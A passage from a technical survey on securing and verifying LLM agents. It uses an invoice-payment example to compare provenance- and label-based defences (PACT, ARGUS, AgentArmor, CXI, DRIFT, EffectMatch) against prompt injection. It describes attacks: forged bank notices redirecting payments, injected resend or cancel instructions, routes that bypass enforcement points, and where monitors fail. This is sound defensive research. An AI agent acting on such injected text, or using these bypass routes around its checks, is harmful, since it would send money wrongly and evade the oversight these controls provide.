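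Each binding refers to a single source, so labels are not combined at this level. If an argument depended on two values, such as a total minus a deposit, the graph would need a separate subtraction step, which the verifier could repeat.

Checking that two values are equal does not detect an attack that changes which record the value comes from. Many companies look up a purchase order by the order number printed on the invoice. Suppose the approver had bound B's argument to that number instead of to the invoice number from the user. An attacker who is also a registered supplier could alter the invoice to show the number of their own order for the same total. B would then return the attacker's account from the company's database, D would use that account, and the comparison would pass.

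### Labels that travel with the data

A label records how far to trust a value, and each step passes it on to whatever the step produces. Take two levels of integrity, low for data that an outsider could have written and high for everything else. A value computed from v_1, …, v_n then gets the label

I(v) = min(I(v_1), …, I(v_n))

so one low input makes the result low. Confidentiality combines the other way, because a text that quotes one secret is itself secret:

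K(v) = max(K(v_1), …, K(v_n))

A payment tool can require high-integrity inputs, and an outgoing email tool can reject high-confidentiality data. In the attack with the altered order number, the number has low integrity, so the account that B returns using it also has low integrity. The label check therefore blocks the payment, which the equality check allowed.

But labels can't distinguish two sources that have the same label. If the agent took the account from the purchase order for invoice 2088, the account would have a high-integrity label but belong to the wrong supplier. The equality check would catch that, so a verifier should use it along with the labels.

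A verifier that keeps one label per call, rather than one per argument, can't distinguish a correct run from the run with the forged notice. In the correct run, D takes an amount labeled low from the invoice and an account labeled high from the purchase order, so the minimum is low. In the run with the forged notice, both values are labeled low, so the minimum is also low.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, constructed a similar case with an email tool and proved that any monitor that makes one decision per call must either block a legitimate email or let an attack through. They also tested defences on 17 scenarios, supplying the correct labels. Their reimplementation of FIDES, a defence that labels data but allows or blocks each call as a whole, permitted 66.7% of the legitimate actions and stopped 37.5% of the attacks. Their own monitor, which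 checks each argument separately, made no mistakes. They built the scenarios around this problem, so the result shows that the problem is real but not how often it occurs.

### PACT: provenance for each argument

The PACT monitor gives every argument of every tool one of six roles. A target is where something goes, such as a recipient, web address or account. The other roles are command, credential, content, selector (which object to use) and control (settings that change a tool's behaviour). PACT allows a web page to supply content but not a target.

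Each value carries its set of origins O, a level of trust τ and a set B of obligations that somebody still has to meet. When two values combine, PACT merges all three:

merge(⟨O_1, τ_1, B_1⟩, ⟨O_2, τ_2, B_2⟩) = ⟨O_1 ∪ O_2, min(τ_1, τ_2), B_1 ∪ B_2⟩

Before a call runs, PACT checks that each argument is trusted enough for its role, that none of its origins is forbidden for that role, and that no obligation remains unmet. The trust levels, from highest to lowest, are trusted constants, the user's words, tool results, and external text.

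An account is a target, and by default a target's value must come from a source trusted at least as much as the user's own words. The notice is external text, so PACT would block the payment to the account ending in 9026. It would also block the correct payment to the account ending in 4417, because a result from an internal database ranks below the user's words. To allow the correct payment, the builder would have to give the purchase order database a higher rank or permit an exception.

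PACT applies exact rules to provenance that is often inexact. It first looks for an exact match between a value and the user's words or an earlier result. Next it looks for a recognisable transformation of a known value, and it uses a language model for most of the remaining cases. PACT assigns low trust to values of unclear origin in sensitive arguments. On 20 real tools, this procedure identified the correct origin in 77.4% of cases, and the automatic role assignment was correct in 87.1%. In a further test, scattered role errors did limited damage, but PACT stopped only 40% of attacks when Fan and colleagues deliberately labelled every target as content.

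They also ran PACT on AgentDojo with five models. On the three they call the strongest, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 38.1% to 46.4% of user tasks, compared with 28.9% to 30.9% with CaMeL and 46.4% to 59.8% with no defence. For the other two models, the paper's text gives 96.3% security but its table gives 100%. The security result is weaker than it looks, because only one to three of the 27 attacks per model succeeded even without a defence. With no successes in 27 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. The gain in completed tasks over CaMeL is better supported, since it is based on 97 tasks per model.

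A verifier with good step records can improve on PACT's guesses about where values came from. If an interpreter copied the account from B to D, the records can show that D's account came from B. The verifier has to guess only when a model chose the value.

PACT misses attacks that change which tool the agent calls. Suppose text in the invoice leads the agent to call cancel_order with the number 2087. The user supplied the number, so every argument passes. The check on the order of steps would catch this call, because the graph for the invoice task contains no cancel_order step.

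### ARGUS: evidence for each argument

Taking the minimum can be too strict when a value has several sources. If the invoice and the purchase order both give the supplier's real account, the account arguably has one low source and one high source. The minimum is low, although the purchase order alone is enough to justify the payment. ARGUS, the defence by Weng and colleagues, instead checks whether trustworthy evidence is sufficient by itself.

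ARGUS builds a graph of everything the agent reads and does. For each model call, it adds edges from all the text in the model's input to the action the model produced. When the agent reads something new, a small model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it makes a claim that conflicts with the task or that nothing earlier in the graph supports. The agent can still read an anomalous passage, but the passage doesn't count as evidence for an action that changes something.

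When the agent proposes such an action, a second model call traces each argument back to the passages that support it. If any passage is anomalous, another call checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the argument. A final check compares the action with limits derived from the user's request. For the forged notice, ARGUS should find that nothing supports the change of bank and that the purchase order lists a different account. It would then block the payment and tell the agent what to verify before trying again.

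On AgentLure, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. The share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 92.5% to 87.5%, and the agent used 24% more tokens. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 5.0%.

Most of this protection comes from the first judgement about which passages to trust. When Weng and colleagues treated every document as one benign passage, the attack success rate on AgentLure rose to 25.0%. Removing any other component raised it only to between 7.5% and 11.2%. GPT-4o-mini makes that first judgement by reading text the attacker may have written, and it may classify a false claim as benign if the claim fits the task well. A verifier can therefore use an ARGUS verdict as an indication, but can't recompute it as it can an equality check.

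### AgentArmor: a dependence graph rebuilt from the trace

Some traces contain only messages and tool calls, with no record of where each argument came from. AgentArmor, the system described in *AGENTARMOR*, reconstructs the missing links. It works while the agent runs and aborts the run when it finds a violation, but the same analysis could also examine a finished trace. It builds the graph in five stages:

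1. It makes a node of each prompt, piece of reasoning, tool name, argument and result, and links them in the order in which they occurred.
2. For each tool name, a language model reads everything that came before and identifies the prompts or results that led the agent to choose that tool. These links become control edges.
3. For each argument, the model identifies where the value came from. These links become data edges.
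4. A registry of tools adds effects that the trace doesn't show, such as the folder that a download creates.
5. AgentArmor merges the control and data edges into one graph, called a program dependence graph.

AgentArmor then applies a type system, a set of rules that gives each node a type and rejects combinations that don't fit. A node's type consists of an integrity level, a confidentiality level (each low, medium or high) and any rules specific to that node. Known tools and data get their levels from the registry. Other nodes inherit theirs along the edges, again taking the minimum for integrity and the maximum for confidentiality. The choice of a tool has its own node, so AgentArmor labels it too, while PACT does not. Finally, AgentArmor checks that no low-integrity node feeds one that requires higher integrity, that no secret flows to a less protected place, and that the node-specific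 rules hold.

For the forged notice, the model should draw a data edge from the invoice to the account in D. The account then gets low integrity, and AgentArmor stops the payment. If the model attributes the account to the purchase order instead, the account gets high integrity and the payment goes through. The type rules are exact, but the most important edges in the graph they check depend on the judgment of a model that also reads the injected text. A model also supplies the labels for any tools or data missing from the registry.

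In the paper's comparison with other defences on AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 72%. The paper gives different figures elsewhere. Its introduction reports an attack success rate of 1.16% and a utility loss of about 6.7%, and the average attack success rates over nine types of attack are 4% with GPT-4o and 3% with GPT-4o-mini. These attack success rates are all low, but a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, a method that AgentDojo's designers deliberately avoided.

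The loss of utility was small only in runs without attacks. Under attack, the GPT-4o agent completed only 48% of user tasks, because AgentArmor aborts the whole run when it detects an injection. AgentArmor took 20.9 seconds to run, and building the graph took about 70% of that time.

Most of the failures happened because the user had delegated a decision to a document, so AgentArmor treated the attacker's instructions in it as authorised. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice precisely, and the attacker had written instructions into the notice. AgentArmor has a stricter setting that forbids such delegation. This catches more attacks but also blocks legitimate tasks that depend on instructions in a file.

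### Where the bytes came from and what influenced the choice

The attack with the altered order number and the one with cancel_order both used data from a trusted source, but the attacker influenced which data the agent used, or what for. The provenance of a string's bytes is where the agent copied them from, while the provenance of influence covers everything that affected the choice of that string. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this distinction for tool names, which an agent always copies from a trusted list, even when an attacker's text determines which one it picks.

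A check that compares bytes can treat an attacker's choice as the user's. Suppose the user's message mentions the accounts of two suppliers, and text an attacker put in the invoice causes the model to pay the wrong one. The account number exactly matches one in the user's message, so PACT's first test assigns it the user's trust level.

In an ordinary program, an analyst can follow influence through the code. If a function copies one field and never reads another, the second can't affect the result. A language model computes each word from everything in its context, so nobody can rule out any of the documents it has read by inspecting its output. Without further evidence, the only safe label for a value that a model chose is

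I(output) = min I(x), over every x in the context

After the model reads the invoice, this rule marks every argument the model chooses as low-integrity, including the account it correctly took from the purchase order.

Some methods estimate influence more precisely, but none is reliable enough to settle a dispute about a payment. AgentArmor uses a second model to judge influence. That model can use the agent's stated reasoning, which may not be the real reason for the choice. Other methods measure the attention the agent's model gives each part of its input, which requires access to the model's internals. A verifier could also remove the invoice from the context, run the model again and see whether the call changes. But if the invoice and a stored note both contain the attacker's account, removing either one alone leaves the call unchanged, so the test wrongly finds no influence from either.

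An interpreter avoids the problem for copied values. In CaMeL, for example, the planning model writes the instruction to copy the account from B to D before the invoice is read. The invoice can't influence that choice, so the verifier needs to check only the bytes.

### Branches, summaries and memory

Data can also influence a run by determining which branch is taken, even if it is never passed to a step as an argument. Suppose the approved graph had two payment steps, each with an account fixed by the approver, and the supplier's name on the invoice determined which one ran. Both accounts would be literals and pass every check on arguments, but whoever wrote the name would decide which supplier got the money.

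The label of a step therefore has to include the values that decided whether it ran, as it does in SPA. For D, these are the two totals:

I(decision to run D) = min(I(total from A), I(total from B)) = low

The verifier can compute this from the trace, because record 4 lists the sources of both totals. Santos-Grueiro tracks the provenance of a call's fields separately from that of the decision to make the call, which includes its timing, retries and order. The separation is useful because an attacker who can't change the account may still gain by making the agent pay twice.

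If a model summarises ten invoices in one call, text in the fourth can change the summary's figures for the ninth, so every figure needs the lowest label of all ten. A builder can avoid this by summarising each invoice in a separate call and combining the results with ordinary code.

A tool can also hide a summary's source by giving its output a new label regardless of the input. Fan and colleagues describe web page text that passes through an intermediate tool and comes out with the higher trust level of a tool result. The trust level no longer shows that the text came from the page, but the set of origins still includes it, so PACT blocks the value where that origin is forbidden. When they turned off the tracking of origins across steps, the share of attacks stopped fell from 100% to 80%, while the amount of legitimate work completed did not change. It is safer for every tool's output to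 inherit the labels of its inputs unless someone has reviewed the tool and approved an exception.

The same problem can last for days when the agent stores values in memory. If the agent saves the account from the forged notice, the entry looks like the company's own note the next day. Each memory entry therefore needs to keep the origins and label it had when the agent wrote it, along with the digest of the record of that write. The program should treat an entry without a label as low integrity. It also has to propagate labels when it merges or shortens old entries. This maintenance often runs outside any task and may not produce step records.

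### Values from another agent

An agent may get a value from another agent whose trace it has never seen. DIAT (2019), by Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, addresses a similar problem for autonomous devices such as drones. These devices act on data they receive from each other, so the receiver needs evidence that the sender produced the data correctly. Attesting all of the sender's software for each message would be too slow for a small device. DIAT instead divides the software into small, isolated modules and monitors the data that passes between them. It then needs control-flow attestation only for the modules that produced or processed that data.

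The same idea would let a purchasing department's agent supply the account for invoice 2087 without revealing its whole trace. It would send the account with the signed records of the steps that led to it, and the receiver could check those records and adopt their labels. DIAT saves work because most modules never touch the data in question. An agent whose language model reads everything loses this saving, because the model is in effect one large module that touches all the data. To benefit, the purchasing agent would have to fetch the account with ordinary code or in a model call that reads nothing else.

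As with a notarised transcript, correct processing doesn't make the original data true. A drone can process a faked satellite signal without error.

Handoffs between agents were also the weakest point of ARGUS. Weng and colleagues had people rewrite every attack on AgentLure with full knowledge of the defence. The overall attack success rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%, but for misleading handoffs it rose from 2.5% to 15.0%, or from 1 of 40 attacks to 6.

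### How labels spread, and who may lift them

Labels that follow every influence soon cover most of a run. Here is a correct run of the invoice task, with the invoice rated low and the company's database rated high:

| Item | Depends on | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| result of A | the supplier's invoice | low |
| result of B | the user's invoice number and the database | high |
| result of C | totals from A and B | low |
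| amount in D | A | low |
| account in D | B | high |
| decision to run D | C | low |
| receipt and email | all of D | low |

If the payment tool required high integrity for everything, the company could never pay an invoice. SPA's label check had the same problem. Checking each argument by its role helps. In tests with correct labels, Fan and colleagues found that PACT allowed 8.3% of legitimate actions when it applied the strictest requirement to the whole call, 58.3% when it used one threshold for each type of tool, and 100% when it gave the arguments separate roles. But roles can't help with the decision to run D, which depends on the invoice by design.

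The remaining cases need a release, an authorised exception that lets a low-integrity value be used for a stated purpose. Information-flow research calls this endorsement, and uses declassification for the equivalent exception for secrets, although many papers on agents use the second word for both. The invoice task needs two releases:

- The total from the invoice may become the amount in D if it equals the total in the purchase order.
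- A match in C may trigger D once.

The first gives an attacker no choice of amount, because only one value passes the test. The second lets an attacker choose between paying and asking the user, but the approver accepted that branch steering when approving the graph. In general, a release that accepts any of k values gives an attacker log₂ k bits of choice, and these bits add up over repeated releases. Ten uses of a yes-or-no release allow up to 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. A release for "any account that looks valid" allows so many choices that the label gives practically no protection.

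The approver should authorise releases before the run, as part of the signed graph. The model that runs the task can't authorise them, because the attacker's text may have influenced it. In Santos-Grueiro's design, a model can propose a value, but the value keeps its low label until trusted code has checked it and issued the release. A person can decide unusual cases during the run, provided the screen shows where the value came from. An official who sees only "pay 1,840 euros to the account ending in 9026?" has no reason to suspect the invoice.

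PACT records a release as a certificate

d = (r, s, ρ, τ_max)

where r is the failed check that the certificate lifts, s the trusted procedure that issued it, ρ the roles for which it is valid, and τ_max the highest trust it can give. The value's original origins stay in its record, with s added. For payments, limiting a release to a role is too broad. A certificate for targets could cover both an account and an email address, since both have that role. Santos-Grueiro limits each release to one destination field, which is safer.

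The release then becomes a record in the trace, and the verifier can check it like any other step:

| What the verifier checks | For the amount in D |
|---|---|
| Authority | the approved graph permits this release, or a person with the right key signed it |
| Value | the released digest is the digest of the amount in record 5 |
| Destination | run, step D, argument "amount", and no other |
| Condition | the totals in records 1 and 3 are equal when the verifier compares them again |
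| Procedure | the digest of the checking code is the one that the approver signed |
| History | the record still lists the invoice as an origin |
| Number of uses | one |

The condition for a release matters most, because a valid signature on the release doesn't show that anyone checked the condition. If the condition is a person's judgement, the verifier can't repeat it and should report whose judgement it accepted. If a model made the decision, as in SIEVE or ARGUS, the verifier should report which model.

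A release lifts a label but doesn't change a binding. If the supplier really has changed banks, releasing the account given in the notice wouldn't make the payment pass, because step D must still take the account from the purchase order. The purchasing department should confirm the change with the supplier, using contact details it already has, and correct the order. The agent can then read the new account in step B.

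## Checking before the action, after a change of plan and against the final effect

A verifier can run all the checks described so far on a finished trace, but by then the 1,840 euros may have left the account. An enforcement point can run most of them before each call. Both need a rule for when the agent has a good reason to leave the approved graph, and neither will detect a payment tool that does something besides paying.

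### Before the call or after the run

Just before step D, the enforcement point has the records of A, B and C and the payment the agent proposes. It can replay the path so far, compare the account with the one in the purchase order, and refuse the call. An audit after the run has more evidence but fewer ways to act on it:

| | Check before each call | Audit after the run |
|---|---|---|
| What it can prevent | the call it refuses | further damage, and any payment the bank is still holding |
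| Delay | added to every call | none during the run, but hours or days may pass before anyone learns of a violation |
| What it needs to see | the proposed call, the records so far and the current state | the whole trace and the bank's own records |
| What it misses | later steps and the call's actual effects | anything that no record shows |

Checks that apply fixed rules add almost no delay, while those that consult a language model, such as AgentArmor's, can take many seconds.

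Even a slow and careful check before the call has too little information to catch some violations. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 38 pairs of simulated business tasks. The approver saw exactly the same information for both tasks in a pair, but one call had only its stated effect and the other also had a hidden one. An approver therefore had to let through as many harmful calls as clean ones. GPT-5.6 Sol let through 8 pairs and withheld 30. A check that examined the results afterwards distinguished the clean call from the harmful one in all 38 pairs.

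### Every route to the payment

An enforcement point controls only the calls that pass through it. If step D uses the pay tool but the agent can also run shell commands, the agent may be able to call the bank's service directly. It could also save a payment file in a folder that the finance software uploads every night, or redirect the next payment by changing the supplier's account in the company's database.

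Santos-Grueiro lists seven families of side effects that need this control: files, shell commands, network services, code repositories, stored memory, delegation to other agents, and software packages. The list pairs each family with a bypass test, such as calling the file system through a helper function. Text can also lead to side effects. A comment on a ticket is harmless until a bot reads and acts on it, so the bot's own calls need an enforcement point that treats the comment as untrusted.

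A list of known routes can be incomplete. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions*, instead starts an operation on its PostgreSQL database only after it has classified every route the operation could take as observed or blocked. If the database account can reach an unregistered function or a connection to another database, the operation doesn't run. This is the safer default, but Zhang and colleagues implemented it for one restricted database setup and don't claim to cover everything the database or operating system can do.

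The most effective measure for the invoice is still Rhodes and Kang's rule that only the component that makes approved payments has the bank credentials. The supplier database needs the same protection.

### What can change between check and use

A check establishes only what was true when it ran. The agent reads the supplier's account in step B and pays it in step D. If the purchasing department corrects the order in between, the binding Field(B, account) still passes, because D uses exactly what B returned. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

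In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in AgentDojo. They kept the 66 user tasks with at least two tool calls and judged by hand that 56 of them had a possible gap. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

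Combining the two calls into one tool worked better, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. With all three measures, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong also report that the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, so they probably include only the gaps the monitor detected.

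A shorter gap is harder to exploit, but the order can still change within it. To close the gap, the payment tool can lock the order while it rereads the account and submits the payment. The agent can also send the order's version number with the payment request, and the tool can refuse if the number has changed. Neither is possible when the agent acts on somebody else's web page, which can change between the agent's plan and its action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers found this gap in ten open-source browser agents.

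A database lock also doesn't cover facts stored elsewhere. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, a vendor's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval. The issuer can revoke the certificate without changing its bytes, so a digest check still passes. The paper's protocol therefore places guards on all four kinds of input before the final check and keeps those guards in place until the result is permanent.

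The strict version of the protocol commits an action only if every value the model used is unchanged. The weaker version checks the proposed action against current data and policy, even if the model reasoned from older data. The weaker version seems sufficient for the invoice if it compares the totals again. He and Yu report that their prototype prevented every fault they injected in 28 test histories and added 3.22 milliseconds on average. The guarantee holds only if everyone who can change those inputs respects the guards. A company can require this of its own departments, but not easily of an outside certificate issuer.

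### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro's July 2026 paper describes Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), a gate that checks each call immediately before its side effect. The check covers both what influenced a value and where its bytes came from.

The gate first writes the proposed call as a canonical action manifest:

m = (sink, op, ρ, ν, σ, η, f, p)

| Part | Meaning | For step D |
|---|---|---|
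| sink, op | the tool and the operation | the bank's payment service; transfer |
| ρ | task and run | invoice 2087, this run |
| ν | policy version | finance rules, version 12 |
| σ | trusted snapshot of the state the tool acts on | the current order and supplier record |
| η | one-use number | new for this payment |
| f | protected fields | amount and account |
| p | payloads that the tool interprets | the payment file, if the bank takes one |

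The gate admits the call only if three kinds of authority all refer to this manifest:

Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

Field authority concerns the values. If W is text that an outsider could have written and X is a protected field, the rule is

W ↛ X, unless W → authorised release → X

Everything that influenced a field must either be trusted or be released for that field under the narrow exception described in the previous section. At least one source must also authorise the exact value.

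Effect authority concerns arguments that work like small programs. A payment file called "invoice-2087" could contain two transfers, so the gate has to check what the bank will do with the file. In CXI, an adapter for each kind of payload works out the effect, and separate code authorises or rejects it. For a change to a code repository, the authorisation fixes the starting version, the file paths, and the contents before and after, so applying the same change to a different version requires a new authorisation.

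Invocation authority concerns whether the call may happen at all. Suppose the invoice includes a claim that the first transfer failed and an instruction for the agent to send it again. The amount, account and effect would all be correct, but nobody has authorised a second payment. The gate therefore requires a capability, a one-use permission that specifies the tool, the operation, its place in the sequence, the number of retries and an expiry time.

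A ledger marks the capability as used for this manifest's digest and returns an execution lease, which the tool needs to run. The ledger processes simultaneous requests as if they arrived one after another, so two copies of the same call can't both get a lease. If someone changes the amount after the check, the digest no longer matches and the call fails.

Santos-Grueiro tested simplified versions of the gate on 20 constructed attacks to see whether it needs all three authorities. A version that tracked only the provenance of arguments stopped 12 attacks, one with field permissions but no call ledger stopped 10, and one with a call ledger but no field check stopped 8. The full gate stopped all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions.

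The larger tests used live models. On AgentDojo, 720 episodes with 1,739 model calls produced 199 safe completions. This is 28%, but it isn't CXI's completion rate, because the total pools six test conditions with different defences. The gate issued 204 leases, and Santos-Grueiro observed no escapes, meaning executed actions that lacked authority for a field, an effect or the invocation. In 400 further episodes, agents had to change code in repositories:

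| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| The gate could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| Valid output, but no authority for the effect | 61 |
| Authorised and executed, but the task failed | 35 |

Again there were no escapes. A gate that refused every call would also have none, so the result is meaningful only because an authorised change went through in 266 episodes. The 73 parse failures reflect the models' output more than the gate's security. The 61 refusals may include both harmful and useful changes, which the totals don't separate. In the 35 failed tasks, the changes had all the required authority but still didn't do the job, so a lease doesn't guarantee that a change will complete its task.

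In one adversarial test of the gate, the models proposed unauthorised field values in 196 of 300 cases, and none of those values reached a tool. But an escape is a violation of the policy as written, so a payment to the wrong account doesn't count as one if the policy authorises that account. An audit of the policies for 24 tools initially found 18 gaps, half of them serious, including approvals written in ordinary language and releases without a fixed destination.

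CXI also has explicit non-goals. It assumes that the host, tools and approvals are trustworthy, and it doesn't judge the quality of the work. It can't guarantee that the checking code recognises every harmful effect, show what happened inside a model hosted by another company, or make an outside service act exactly once. Since a compromised host could falsify the evidence, a bank that distrusts the operator would still need the attestation described earlier.

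### Changing the plan during the run

Suppose read_order can't find the purchase order because finance has moved it to an archive. After three failed attempts, the approved graph ends the run. Searching the archive would find it, but the graph has no step for that.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, propose rules for such deviations. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planner writes the expected sequence of tools and a checklist of their arguments. If the agent later proposes a different tool, the decision depends on what that tool can do:

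| Type of tool | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | search the archive | allow |
| Write | change the supplier's record | a model decides whether the call fits the user's request; if not, ask the user |
| Execute, which involves a third party | pay or send an email | the same as for Write |

When the model approves a Write or Execute call, DRIFT adds it to the plan. Another component, the isolator, masks instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the parts had these effects:

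| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.67% | 63.55% |
| Fixed plan | 2.14% | 43.22% |
| Plan with revisions | 5.41% | 58.48% |
| Plan with revisions and isolator | 1.35% | 57.29% |

Revising the plan recovered most of the lost tasks but more than doubled the attack success rate compared with the fixed plan. Adding the isolator brought the rate below the fixed plan's. The isolator depends on a model that reads the attacker's text, but text written to fool that model raised the overall rate only to 2.05%. In the banking suite, the same text raised the rate from 4.86% to 7.64%. The tests counted every question to the user as a refusal, so they don't show how often a real user would approve a harmful request. All the models tested date from 2024.

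DRIFT's rule for reads, like IPIGuard's, is too permissive for a payment because a read can leak data. The approver can permit searches of the archive in advance. Any new step that changes something should go back to the approver who signed the original graph. If a model approves the step instead, the verifier should record this in its verdict, as with SIEVE.

The approver also has to link the new graph to the old one. If g_k is the digest of version k and h_i the latest digest in the trace's hash chain, the approver can sign

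σ_k = Sign(K, H("revision", Encode(g_(k−1), g_k, h_i, expiry)))

The verifier then checks records 1 to i against the old version and later records against the new one. Including h_i prevents anyone from using a later revision to excuse an earlier step. The limits must also carry over, or an agent allowed only one payment could make one under each version.

Small revisions can add up to a task that nobody would have approved at the start. An agent asked only to pay an invoice might search the archive, then look up the supplier's new contact details, then enter them in the supplier's record, and finally pay a 20-euro archive fee. Each step seems a reasonable continuation of the one before. DRIFT is vulnerable to this because it adds each approved change to the plan and checks the next call against the updated version. Its experiments measured whether attacks succeeded but didn't measure how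 far the plans had moved from the originals.

A safer rule compares every revision with the first graph and sets limits that apply to all of them. For this task, these limits could be 1,840 euros in total, one recipient and no changes to supplier records. The archive fee, however small, would then need the approver's signature.

### An approved call with an unapproved effect

A call can follow the graph and still do something that nobody approved. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, an agent changes the status of invoice 4711 in a database from "pending" to "paid". The database has a trigger, a piece of code that runs automatically when certain data change, and the trigger adds a notification. The call was approved and returned success, but the application hadn't approved the notification.

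EffectMatch therefore asks the application to approve an outcome as well as an action. A is the list of permitted changes, and E is the list of changes that the system finds:

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; one new notification}

If E is complete and equals A, the result is exact. If E is complete but differs from A, as here, the result has diverged. If the system can't establish that E is complete, the result is indeterminate. The application has to write A before the run, from the request, the initial data and the business rules. If the agent supplied A or E, the check would rely on the agent being checked.

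On a database, the check has four stages:

1. A signed licence ties A to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan and one execution. EffectMatch marks the licence as used before the first effect, so a crash can't make it valid again.
2. The database runs the command in a private transaction, which it can still undo. EffectMatch records every write to the registered tables, including those made by triggers.
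3. EffectMatch compares the data before and after with A. If the result is exact, it issues a one-use permit for this result, rechecks the database's configuration and makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it undoes them.
4. It saves the verdict, and dependent steps may start only if the verdict is exact.

The prototype authenticates its licences with shared secret keys, so an outside bank would need digital signatures instead.

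The main evaluation used 12 simulated tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. For each, the researchers derived the approved outcome from the request and the initial data before the run. In one task, a customer cancels the unshipped part of an order, and the refund has to be exactly 35. EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result, which were 39 different cases repeated three times each. A simpler control, which discards the changes only if a tool reports an error, accepted all 117 of the wrong runs.

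On three database tasks, hidden triggers added, removed or altered data in 27 runs. A rule that inspected only the submitted command accepted all 27 results, while EffectMatch rejected them all. In a larger comparison with 206 tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 618 correct runs and none of the 492 wrong ones. But the approved outcomes came from earlier correct runs, so the comparison tests how well EffectMatch compares results, not whether people can write good approvals. The approvals for the 12 tasks required hand-written rules, which is probably the biggest drawback of using the system.

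The runtime overhead was small. The check added about 1 millisecond to a typical simulated task, and classifying the database's routes increased the time for one operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. In tests with live agents, EffectMatch saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. The other three succeeded in a rerun after the researchers corrected how a run ends.

EffectMatch gives the strongest protection when a system can hold changes before they become permanent. A bank transfer usually can't be held. For such services, EffectMatch controls the request and reads the result afterwards. If the result is wrong, it can stop the next steps but can't recover the money.

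### A timeout, a blocked vendor and a second payee

Three cases from the invoice task show how the checks divide the work:

| Case | Before the call | On a change of plan | Against the final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats the payment after a timeout | refuses, because D has used its one capability | a second D needs a revision | indeterminate until the bank confirms what happened to the first payment |
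| Finance blocks the vendor after approval | refuses, if it checks the vendor's current status | the old approval has lapsed | finds no fault, because the amount and account are as approved |
| Someone asks for a second payee | refuses, because the graph has no such step | finance approves or rejects a new version | rejects two transfers if the approval lists one |

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a remote service's response is lost, as in the timeout. Simple workflows resent the request and caused a duplicate in all 20 runs. EffectMatch stopped without resending, but so did an ordinary workflow with good retry controls. This case therefore requires a bank that accepts an idempotency key, a number that identifies the payment, rather than a new system. If the agent repeats the request with the same key, the bank returns the first result and doesn't pay again. The capability ledger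 can treat such a repeat as part of the same attempt. Step E has to wait for the bank's answer, or the user might get a receipt for a payment that never happened.

Blocking the vendor doesn't change the invoice, the purchase order or the graph, so every digest still matches. The vendor's status has to be part of the state the approval is tied to, and the payment tool has to check it under a lock held until the bank accepts the transfer. If finance blocks the vendor after that, only the bank can stop the payment. An auditor can tell whether the block came before the bank's acceptance by comparing the time of the block with the time in the bank's signed reply.

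If the request to add the second payee comes from the invoice, the enforcement point should refuse it. If the user writes during the run that 60 euros must also go to a courier, the request is genuine, but the user may not have the authority to add a payee. Finance would have to verify the courier's account and sign a version of the graph with a second payment step and a total of 1,900 euros. The agent might also put both transfers into one payment file and submit it through the existing step D. The order of steps would still be correct, and a check that reads only the amount and account in the call would pass. To catch the second transfer before the money leaves, the enforcement point has to open the file and read the transfers it instructs the bank to make.

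## Testing the verifier, and the harmful runs it will still accept

A verifier with all the checks described so far can still contain mistakes, as Veraison did when it issued a nonce but never compared it. To look for them, the builder can take runs of the invoice task that should pass, alter one thing at a time, and see whether the right check fails.

### Altering one thing at a time

A good starting point is the seven-record run in which the agent read the purchase order at the second attempt and then paid. The tester needs a test key for the recorder so that they can re-sign the trace after most alterations. Otherwise, a trace with the comparison removed fails the signature check, and the check on the order of steps never runs. One fault can hide another in this way. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, traced how commands change on the way from an agent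 to the program that runs them. On one route with two faults, 38 of the 69 failures appeared only after they had repaired the first fault.

| Alteration | Re-sign the trace? | Check that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the comparison (C) | yes | order: the graph has no transition from B to D |
| Swap C and D | yes | order, although the trace contains every required step |
| Make a fourth attempt at B | yes | limit on B |
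| Record "match = true" for totals that differ | yes | the verifier's own comparison |
| Pay the account printed on the invoice | yes | binding for the account |
| Run the task again under a used approval | yes | one-use number |
| Run it under an unused approval after 18:00 | yes | expiry |
| Add a sentence to read_order's description | yes | digest of the tool's definition |
| Change the amount in record 5 | no | hash chain and signature |
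| Delete records 6 and 7 | no | closing record |
| Send old hardware evidence for a new challenge | no | nonce |
| Send no trace at all | no | deadline for traces that are due |

The tester should record both the verdict and which check failed, because a formatting error in the altered file could also cause a rejection.

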